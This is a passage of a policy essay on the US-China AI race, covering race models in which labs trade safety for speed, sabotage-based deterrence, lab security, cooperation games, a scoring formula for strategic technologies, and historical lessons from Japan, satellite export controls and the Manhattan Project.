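When nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of winning. The prize for winning rather than losing is *s* × *e*, so the temptation grows with hostility. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams is one case in *n*. These balance at

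*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum hostility, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If hostility falls by half, neither team cuts any precautions.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
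|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that doesn't know its own capability settles on one cautious compromise, but a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At maximum hostility, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1. A close race between two well-informed enemies is therefore one of the most dangerous situations in the model, and American and Chinese labs can follow each other's progress fairly well from the AI models they release.

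The percentages follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first team takes everything, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that they choose once, without being able to watch and respond to rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all teams equally. Many AI accidents would hurt the company responsible more than its rivals. A lab whose AI system wiped its customers' files would lose those customers, so it has a commercial reason to be careful that the model omits.

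Safety and speed are also only partly in conflict. Testing delays a release, but a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

The model is still useful for showing what changes when a race between companies becomes a race between states. OpenAI would probably rather see Anthropic build a safe, very powerful AI than see a catastrophe, so *e* between them is well below 1. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may regard the other side's success as almost as bad as a catastrophe, which would put *e* close to 1. If they pass that attitude on to their labs, the labs will take fewer precautions, even if their engineers are no more reckless than before.

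*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a bigger disaster may not restrain anyone, and that players can race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is" when the first to finish gets a large advantage. For example, if a rival is certain to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and releasing yours first would also carry a 10% chance, you face the same risk either way. Your decision then depends only on the advantage of being first, not on the size of the disaster. The size matters again if you can persuade the rival to wait too.

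### Racing for a decisive lead

In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. His answer included "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to him. The phrase sums up the argument for racing, which is that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) gains a lasting advantage.

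Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang drew a different conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Common Dreams summarises it, a country that openly tries to be the only one with superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Each side holds back because it expects sabotage, a stand-off they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

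Whether a rival would really attack depends on what it believes. Roughly, it attacks if

chance the project brings decisive power × chance sabotage stops it × harm avoided > cost of retaliation

Suppose a rival would suffer a harm of 100 if an AI project gave its owner decisive power, and a harm of 20 from retaliation if it sabotaged the project. Sabotage has a 50% chance of working. If the rival thinks the project has a 30% chance of producing decisive power, it expects sabotage to avoid a harm of 15, which is less than the harm from retaliation, so it leaves the project alone. If it puts that chance at 50%, it expects to avoid 25 and attacks the same project. A president who tells the world that the winner takes everything therefore raises the estimate that might lead a rival to attack.

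IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises of deterrence one by one, starting with the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. But AI progress has no definite end point, so the gap in capabilities is what matters. If Chinese models always remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to be disempowered. Gradual progress also makes deterrence hard to operate, because a rival can't easily say which advance will bring an attack. An early attack would start a war over an ordinary product, but a later one may come too late.

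Sabotage also requires a visible target. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says China operates models that aren't public, so outsiders can't see their capabilities. Researchers would also still know how to build a better algorithm after a data centre was bombed. Supporters of deterrence can reply that the threat can deter even if sabotage might fail. Developers still need huge data centres for their experiments, and Iran has shown that such places are easy to hit. But a threat credible enough to deter can also start a war if one side mistakes a routine upgrade for a bid for dominance.

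RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force against each other's AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents observations from early plays as hypotheses. That seems right, since players face no real consequences for ordering a strike.

The main premise of the case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. Opponents reply that, if so, other states would regard an American project as a threat to their existence. The United States could then race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might still win. The first condition contradicts the premise that everyone understands how important superintelligence is. The second is doubtful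 for such large projects. The third means a close race, which America might lose.

They add two dangers that would remain even without a war. The winner might lose control of its system because it had rushed to build it. If it kept control, it would have so much power that its own democracy might not survive.

This argument is persuasive against an openly declared race to a monopoly, but weaker against an undeclared one. A country might win such a race through a series of commercial releases, each a little better than the last. Secrecy may also be easier than the argument assumes, now that some leading models need fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. An American official could also reply that China won't stop just because America does.

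*Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers that last point by questioning whether the rival's choice is fixed. Racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that speeds up because China might do so is partly causing what it fears. The main disagreement is over how large this effect is. If Beijing would build the same systems on the same schedule whatever Washington did, America would lose its lead and gain little by holding back. China's labs are private companies with their own customers, which suggests they wouldn't slow down much for diplomatic reasons alone. But they also learn a great deal from American models, so they would slow down if America did.

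CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a position between these camps. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. It considers four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one is on the cusp of it
- one has it and the other doesn't
- both have it

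The second and third phases look the most dangerous, because the country behind may believe it is running out of time. But nobody may know which phase they are in. CNAS concedes that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

The CNAS report recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. CNAS defends this combination by arguing that policymakers have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they can't eliminate it. That is reasonable, but Chinese officials can read the report too, and preparations for theft and intervention will make the diplomacy harder.

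The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that gives a decisive or permanent advantage. If that is right, racing to reach such a threshold and threatening to bomb anyone who gets close are both mistakes, because both assume it exists. Evidence on whether leads in AI compound could eventually settle the disagreement, but that evidence is limited for now.

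### What a winner would win

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, by Andrew Lohn, is about what comes after winning the AI race. In Lohn's account, a country first develops and deploys better AI. That AI then has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and somebody needs a theory of victory, a plan for turning that advantage into profit, security or military success while an opponent tries to prevent it.

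A lead in AI can fail to become a strategic advantage at any of several steps. A country whose model finds software flaws faster than anyone else's loses its advantage if the rival repairs its systems first. Even if the attack works, the attackers may steal thousands of documents and learn nothing that changes a negotiation. If three steps each have an independent 70% chance of success, all three succeed only 34% of the time.

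Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. For each type, better AI might be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. He expects only a few decisive advantages, because things other than AI also hold people back and adversaries respond. The lead in AI may also be too small and too brief to be decisive.

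Lohn then sorts plans for using an advantage into six theories of victory. Under *dominance*, a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one. He regards this as the main American approach so far, both among companies and in foreign policy. *Denial* means stopping adversaries from achieving their goals. Export controls and intellectual property protection are meant to do this. *Cooperation* means seeking gains that everyone can share, for example by spreading the supply chain across partners.

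Dominance requires a large, lasting lead, but the available measurements show leads of only months. Denial can work without any lead in models if a country controls something its rival needs, such as chipmaking machines. Cooperation requires neither, but both sides must care more about their own gains than about the gap between them, which means a low *k*. A government that pursues dominance with a lead sufficient only for denial will probably not achieve it.

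Even a short lead can be useful. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that breakthroughs made with AI will spread rapidly to America's rivals, and that the short time before they do is Washington's opportunity. It proposes a "conversion machine", meaning government bodies that can assess a discovery and build something useful from it before others do. The idea is consistent with Lohn's chain, since it puts the effort into the later links. But these bodies would have to work fast, and the Pentagon's record with its target database isn't encouraging.

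An AI lead can also make a country worse off. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. Three are fairly obvious gains: economic growth, influence over the information people see, and new military capabilities. The other two are AGI's political effects and loss of control over it, and either could weaken the country that develops it first. Mass unemployment there would be one example.

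*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) defines winning as accumulating net benefits, which are the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 100 a year and loses 30 to accidents, it nets 70. A rival that gains only 90 but loses 10 nets 80, and its lead grows by 10 every year. On this measure, safety is part of competing. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues could still hold, because a single decisive breakthrough could end the contest before the accidents had added up. But a government that expects a long contest has a selfish reason to give up some gains for safety.

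### Securing a lab against a state

Companies protect trade secrets against competitors, who mostly obey the law. Once governments see a model as a source of power, a lab has to expect foreign intelligence services to target it, and they have far more money and can bribe or threaten its staff. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities* and concluded that private labs face state threats that no company can deal with alone.

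RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, and the top two levels are meant to stop states. Belfield reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no company had reached level 3. Labs have had two years to improve since then, but Belfield expected that they would need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels.

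A firm that considers only its own losses will usually buy too little protection against theft. For example, a model might face a 20% chance each year of being stolen by spies. The theft would cost the company $3 billion in lost sales and the rest of the country $20 billion, while good protection would cost $2 billion a year. The company's expected annual loss is only $0.6 billion, so it won't pay for the protection. The country's expected loss, including the company's, is $4.6 billion, so the protection is worth buying. This is the externality in Ding and Dafoe's formula, and one of the clearest cases in AI where a state can help. Gekker and colleagues recommend public money for security that companies can't justify commercially.

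Their interviewees ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. The list also includes tamper-resistant hardware to hold a model's weights (the trained parameters a thief would want) and better sharing of information about attacks, including classified warnings from governments to labs. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could increase its business. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but the ranking is still a survey of opinion in a field where many people sell security.

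Protecting a lab from foreign states also affects whom it hires. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff until the Commerce Department exempted them. Nationality is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether somebody will steal a model, since spies recruit citizens too. An American lab that excluded foreigners would lose many good researchers, and some would take what they know to its competitors. Gekker and colleagues favour vetting designed around access to sensitive AI capabilities. That is a better approach, because somebody who designs the company's website doesn't need the same checks as somebody who can copy the weights.

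Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the abilities of the publicly released models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. Even perfect security for the weights doesn't stop customers from doing this. The lab can limit or refuse suspicious customers, but it then loses sales that pay for the next model. A state that pushes its labs to turn away too many foreign customers may therefore shrink the lead it wanted to protect.

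Secrecy has mixed effects on safety. In the race model, teams that know less about each other's capabilities often take more care. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and any agreement to slow down would depend on trust or inspection. Secrecy inside a country also means outside researchers find fewer of a lab's mistakes.

### What still allows cooperation

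Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 4 (its favourite) to 1 (its least favourite), and the numbers show only the order of preference.

| Type of game | Both hold back | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
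| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. *Against racing to AGI* attributes this picture to people who favour racing, and disputes it. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, suggests that chicken may be more apt. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and a crash is the worst result for both, so each tries to scare the other into swerving. In an assurance game, each country is happy to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

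Several recent papers conclude that restraint can serve a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Without a way to punish cheating, restraint would last only if both governments believed that winning alone is worse than nobody winning, which would put them in something like the assurance game. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence won't believe that. Evidence about how hard such systems are to control could therefore help an agreement more than goodwill would.

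*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a gloomier RAND model, in which cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

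Kluth writes that repeated play brought stability in the Cold War, but doubts that AI is stable enough for that to happen again. Root's model supports this doubt. Repetition discourages cheating when players expect to be punished later, but the threat of punishment does not deter a player who might win the contest for good by cheating. Restraint therefore depends partly on whether a decisive lead is possible.

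Governments can cooperate before they have that answer. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. A channel can help a government explain that an outage was an accident or warn of a criminal group without giving up a lead.

Some companies want to slow down too. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down and offered outside auditors permanent access to his company's systems. Common Dreams reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Trump's remark about winning came the next day. The leading firms were asking for restraint and the government was resisting it, the reverse of the usual picture of greedy companies and cautious officials. The companies' motives may be mixed, because rivals who slow down together also save money on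 research. None of them could safely slow down alone, but a state could have made their promise to slow down binding.

Belfield describes a larger proposal, which is to merge projects into a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs at shared, heavily secured sites. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one state or by big technology companies. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. An international agency would inspect AI developers much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and countries that refused its rules couldn't import the best chips.

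The concentrated chip supply chain makes this plan more practical than it sounds. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the plan depends on frontier AI needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield admits that better algorithms would weaken the case for it, and they have. The plan took 10^26 calculations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below it. The financial argument for the plan is also weaker than it was, because private companies already pay for frontier training runs without a treaty.

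An allied project wouldn't necessarily make the race safer either. In the race model, merging five teams into two lowers the risk of disaster if nothing else changes. But if the merger also turns several mildly hostile competitors into two blocs that regard each other as enemies, so that *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, the risk is 67% both before and after the merger when everyone's capability is public. The last step in Belfield's plan, agreements with adversaries, may therefore have to come much earlier.

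## Combining the tests and finding errors of judgement

An official deciding whether to restrict a chip, guard a lab or leave a product alone needs to judge one thing at one date. "AI" is too broad to judge, but Ding and Dafoe's formula can be applied to something as narrow as "leading AI chips in December 2026".

### Four cases

The table scores four cases from 0 to 1 on each factor and multiplies each case's scores together. Rivalry is the factor Ding and Dafoe call nationalization. The scores are illustrative, and only the ordering is meaningful.

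| Case | Importance | Externality | Rivalry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Restricted model with strong hacking ability | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Consumer chatbot | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Open-weight model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Chips score high on every test. Every frontier lab needs them, their makers have little reason to account for what a hostile army might do with them, and countries are competing for a limited supply. The restricted model, such as Mythos 5, scores a little lower because its developer already guards against some of the risk and rivals are only months behind. Anyone can download the open-weight model, so nearly all its benefits and harms reach every country. The chatbot's maker collects much of its value through subscriptions, and using it to plan holidays does little to strengthen a country.

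Even the ordering is only partly reliable. If every score might be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the chips could come out anywhere from 0.39 to 0.81 and the restricted model from 0.21 to 0.50. Those ranges overlap, so the chips may not rank first. The ranges for the chatbot and the open-weight model also overlap, but neither goes above about 0.11, so both would still rank below the chips and the restricted model.

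If a rival matches the restricted model within months, the model's rivalry score drops to 0.2 and the result falls from 0.34 to 0.11, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. A restriction that depends on a head start should therefore be reviewed around the time the head start is likely to end. For hacking, the AI Security Institute's estimates for open-weight models suggest a head start of four to seven months. The score for chips should stay accurate for longer, because a rival needs years to build the factories.

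The formula does not determine whether something is a platform. Leading chips may be both a platform and a strategic asset, if Jensen Huang is right that developers build on Nvidia. The restricted model looks strategic but not much of a platform, and a consumer chatbot could become a platform and still matter little to states.

### Dangers that states share

The formula leaves out harm that falls on every country alike, so the open-weight model's 0.04 doesn't mean that it is safe. Ding and Dafoe note that a technology whose benefits spread to rivals may still deserve government attention because those benefits are real. By the same reasoning, a technology that harms every country may deserve attention too.

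An analyst can keep shared effects in view by first multiplying only importance and externality, which gives the effect that firms neglect. The rivalry score then shows how much of that effect falls on one state and how much rivals share. Ding and Dafoe don't make this split, but it follows from their factors.

| Case | Neglected effect | Rivalrous part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
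| Restricted model | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Open-weight model | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Consumer chatbot | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The open-weight model now has the largest shared part, so it gives governments little reason to compete and good reason to work together, for example by exchanging warnings about software flaws. The restricted model gives them considerable reason to do both, which helps explain why they have found it so hard to decide what to do about such models.

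The split still doesn't measure danger properly, because importance mostly reflects usefulness. A model that designs better batteries could be very useful but nearly harmless. Anyone worried about misuse should score the likely harm separately.

### One model, four arguments

The same model can write software for a bank, find flaws in the bank's network, help an officer rank targets and search for a mathematical proof. Someone arguing that advanced AI is strategic can therefore make separate arguments about the economy, hacking, defence and science. All four may rest on one fact, such as the average seven-month lead of American models over Chinese ones.

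Counting that fact four times can make an observer far too confident. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that AI will give one state a lasting advantage, and thinks a seven-month lead is three times as likely if that is true as if it isn't. Learning of the lead should make the observer 75% sure. An observer who treats the four arguments as independent will apply the factor of three four times and end up almost 99% sure.

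The remedy is to write the shared fact down once and then ask what else each argument needs.

| Use | What must be true besides the lead | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Much of the gain stays at home | Productivity, compared across countries |
| Hacking | Defenders at home can use the lead before it closes | Losses from attacks, compared across countries |
| Defence | The armed forces adopt models quickly enough | Time from a model's release to effective use |
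| Science | Rivals can't easily reproduce the discoveries or the system that makes them | Whether rivals soon produce similar results |

Only the last column of the table provides new evidence. The combined case is fragile because all four arguments weaken if the lead disappears.

Unlike evidence, benefits add up across uses. If a model is worth $30 billion a year to a country's businesses and $10 billion to its armed forces, it is worth $40 billion to the country. Businesses and armed forces tend to ignore each other's share. Ding and Dafoe give the example of ARPANET, a computer network that the US military funded to keep information moving after a nuclear attack. Military planners hadn't foreseen that it would lead to technologies behind the internet. Fibre optics, by contrast, began in civilian communications and led to better missile guidance.

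An analyst can draw on all four uses when scoring importance, but has to judge rivalry one use at a time, because a model might give its owner a real advantage in hacking and almost none in pure mathematics.

### What Americans got wrong about Japan

In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan was overtaking them in technology. Government agencies, academics and trade associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe examined this period for two kinds of error: false alarms and overlooked strategic assets.

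A high-tech trade deficit alarmed officials, who set up councils and commissions in response, but the deficit depended on the Commerce Department's practice of counting whole industries. Everything under "Office and Computing Machines" counted as high-tech, including scales and cash registers. When analysts counted only high-tech products, a $17 billion deficit for 1985–88 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

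The United States made a more damaging mistake with machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. In 1986 it negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries, mainly because weapons factories needed the tools. But many of the tools were standard models that several countries could make. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce America's dependence on Japan, and the agreement limited their growth too. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on the few types that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics.

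Almost nobody was monitoring the supply of rayon when Avtex, an American textile company, announced in November 1988 that it was closing because of foreign competition. Avtex turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have worked, but testing and approving them would have taken longer than the remaining rayon would last. The government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

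Avtex suggests a simple check for any input:

time without supply = time to approve a substitute − time the stock will last

If approval takes 18 months and the stock lasts 6, the user faces a year without supply. Nobody can stockpile a model's future answers, so a hospital that loses API access to a foreign model goes without for as long as switching takes. The weak point in the Avtex case was a domestic company, so counting foreign suppliers isn't enough.

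The Pentagon made a different mistake with software. It knew that software was important, and in 1990 it listed software production among the 20 technologies most essential to American weapons. But its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants, and no single service had much reason to solve that problem for the others. The Pentagon promoted a standard language, Ada, through an office whose budget never exceeded $7 million. When it called contractors together to enforce common standards, the Air Force sent nobody. Ada also separated military programmers from commercial software, which was improving faster.

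The lists failed partly because they rated how useful each technology was. That was easier to judge than how much the government needed to do about it, which was the question that mattered. Four influential reports called biotechnology critical, but none assessed whether existing federal funding was enough. A national panel created in 1990 to identify critical technologies published no criteria, leaving the choice to its 13 members.

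Ding and Dafoe chose their examples with hindsight, and they acknowledge that later economic trouble in Japan weakened its machine-tool industry anyway. American officials also got some things right without the formula. They protected supercomputers more than steel, and supercomputer makers gained a lasting advantage from experience and from the software written for their machines. By 1993 American firms had 85% of the European public-sector market for supercomputers.

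### American satellites after 1999

Controls can hurt the industry that makes a technology even when the security concern is real. The American satellite industry is a well-known example, though the damage is easy to exaggerate.

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) recounts how the controls came about. In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from its arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to looser rules for civilian goods with military uses. After two failed Chinese launches, the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral allegedly helped China work out what had gone wrong. Officials worried that this had also helped China's missile programme. Congress put satellites back under ITAR, and the change took effect in March 1999. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that many people disputed the allegations, and that manufacturers complained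 that they were losing customers to European suppliers because of licensing delays.

Figures from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) show that the American market share fell, but the size of the drop depends on what one counts.

| Measure of American share | Before the change | 2002–06 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 42% | 21 |
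| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 65% | 19 |
| Communications satellites in high, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% | 62% | 10 |

The fall is smallest for geosynchronous satellites because that measure leaves out the big low-orbit fleets, such as Iridium's, that American firms launched in the late 1990s. Those fleets made the earlier American share unusually high.

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, manufacturers blamed export controls for the loss of $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mostly because licences took so long. The government refused fewer than 1% of applications. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American rules, and that Arabsat and Telesat Canada chose a European manufacturer partly to avoid the delays. The French company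 Alcatel advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

Hoffner thinks this account overstates the effect of the controls. The American share reached 69% in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. The dot-com crash also hit American satellite companies hard in the early 2000s. The American share of revenue had already fallen to 52% in 1999–2001, about half of the total decline. But manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so customers had probably ordered most of the satellites launched in those years before the rules changed.

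The timing also weakens the story about Alcatel, because its first ITAR-free satellite wasn't launched until April 2005 and that product can't explain a higher share of revenue in 2004. The State Department later found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite had contained controlled American parts.

The controls probably reduced American firms' sales, especially in China, but they can't explain most of the early fall. The later recovery doesn't prove the controls were harmless, because the share might have recovered sooner without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeated the figures for the earlier fall, which end in 2005 and so leave out the recovery. None of these figures measures whether the controls slowed China's missile programme, which was their purpose. When the United States moved commercial satellites out of ITAR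 again in 2014, it kept the ban on selling them to China.

With AI models, the commercial effect of a restriction should be much quicker to measure, because an API customer can leave in days. Analysts would still need to separate that effect from those of other events, such as a rival's new release in the same week. They should also ask whether the restriction achieved its security aim, which they can't tell from usage figures.

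### Who gains from the word "race"

Satellite makers argued against the controls on national security grounds. SpaceNews reported that Marion Blakey, the head of their trade association, called a competitive space industry "a major national security asset" and said that looser export rules would make the country safer. AI companies use security arguments in much the same way.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, argues that since the mid-2010s talk of an AI arms race with China has come mainly from people with industry interests, who use it to resist regulation. It lists a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability among their targets. More recently, the same argument has supported subsidies and public investment. OpenAI has called letting AI companies train on copyrighted work a security imperative.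 Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

But companies don't all gain from the same security policy. The AI Now Institute points out that chip controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and also made Oracle unhappy. Nvidia now promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own AI, which would let Nvidia sell chips to many more governments. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China may not welcome talk of a race, even if a lab that wants fewer rules at home does.

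In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said America needed to beat China. It didn't become law. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems. For deregulation to solve them, it would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation and make the country safer, and Abiri thinks it does none of these.

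Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence against giving up rules permanently for a temporary lead, but a supporter of deregulation can use the same fact. If the lead is only seven months, a 90-day review before release might use up three of them, which helps explain why American companies wanted a shorter one. However, a lab can keep developing its next model while the government tests the current one, so delaying a release needn't delay progress by as much.

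The claim that good rules help innovation is harder to judge. Companies say clear requirements reduce uncertainty, but Abiri acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental regulation. Carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while AI companies release new models every few months. The effect probably depends more on the particular rule than on the amount of regulation.

Abiri is most convincing on safety. Rivals who cut precautions because they fear each other put everyone at risk, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Weak safeguards also help criminals and hostile states that obtain the same models. People who think only about who is ahead are likely to overlook these harms, which are mostly shared.

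None of this shows that the race is imaginary. Companies can profit from real dangers, as smoke alarm makers do from fires. How much a company's claim counts as evidence depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. A lab seeking subsidies would probably say that America must beat China whether or not that were true, so its statement is weak evidence for the claim and no evidence against it. Better evidence comes from things the company doesn't control, such as how long leads last, or from statements against its own interest. For example, Moonshot gave customers a reason to look elsewhere when it reported that its new model was worse at hacking than an unrestricted version.

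Critics should be treated the same way. The AI Now Institute campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and Abiri teaches law at Peking University, but neither fact affects whether deregulation works.

### The atomic bomb as a guide

People who talk of an AI race often compare AI to the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison ubiquitous. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

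People use the comparison to support very different policies, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Some want a crash programme to build AI first, while others want an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the lesson is the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China has learned it better than America.

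Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful only for showing how much power one person can have. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a general-purpose tool for the public to use and improve. Much of the danger from AI comes from what users do after the release.

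Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out an even more basic difference. The US government started and oversaw the bomb project and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies built frontier AI. The bomb is therefore a poor guide to externality in the formula, because no company was selling bombs to customers and neglecting the national interest. It is a better guide to rivalry, at least for military uses. But unlike a bomb, which has very few uses, an AI model has thousands, and states may not be rivals over most of them.

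Historical comparisons can also be too comforting. The historian Tooze (2026) observes in *Against historic normalization* that people tend to choose episodes with reassuring endings. They know that governments managed the nuclear arms race, so comparing AI to it suggests that governments will manage an AI race too.

The race for the atomic bomb is less of a model for AI than people assume. American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided in June 1942 not to rush to build one. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The American project may still have been a sensible precaution, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was terrifying, but the fear was not evidence that Germany was rushing to build one.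 Analysts can check today's fears about China much more easily, because Chinese labs publish many of their models.

The consequences of coming second also matter. The Lowy Institute notes that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but that it is less clear how much being second hurt a country in the Cold War. Anyone who compares AI to the bomb should say which situation they mean.

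### Signs of each error

| Error | Signs of it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The evidence covers a whole industry, or shows only that something is useful | Which product matters, and what firms neglect |
| Missed dependency | Nobody can name the suppliers' suppliers | How long stocks last and how long a substitute takes |
| Mistaking danger for rivalry | The harm would fall on both countries | Whether either would gain on the other |
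| Double counting | Several arguments would collapse if one fact changed | What separate evidence each one has |
| Outdated score | The case rests on a lead that someone measured months ago | What rivals can do now |
| Blaming a control for every loss | The decline began before the control could have had much effect | Dates of orders, recessions and rival products |
| Trusting or dismissing a claim because of who made it | The discussion is mostly about motives | Evidence the speaker doesn't control |
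| Misleading analogy | The same comparison supports opposite policies | Whether it holds for each of the three factors |

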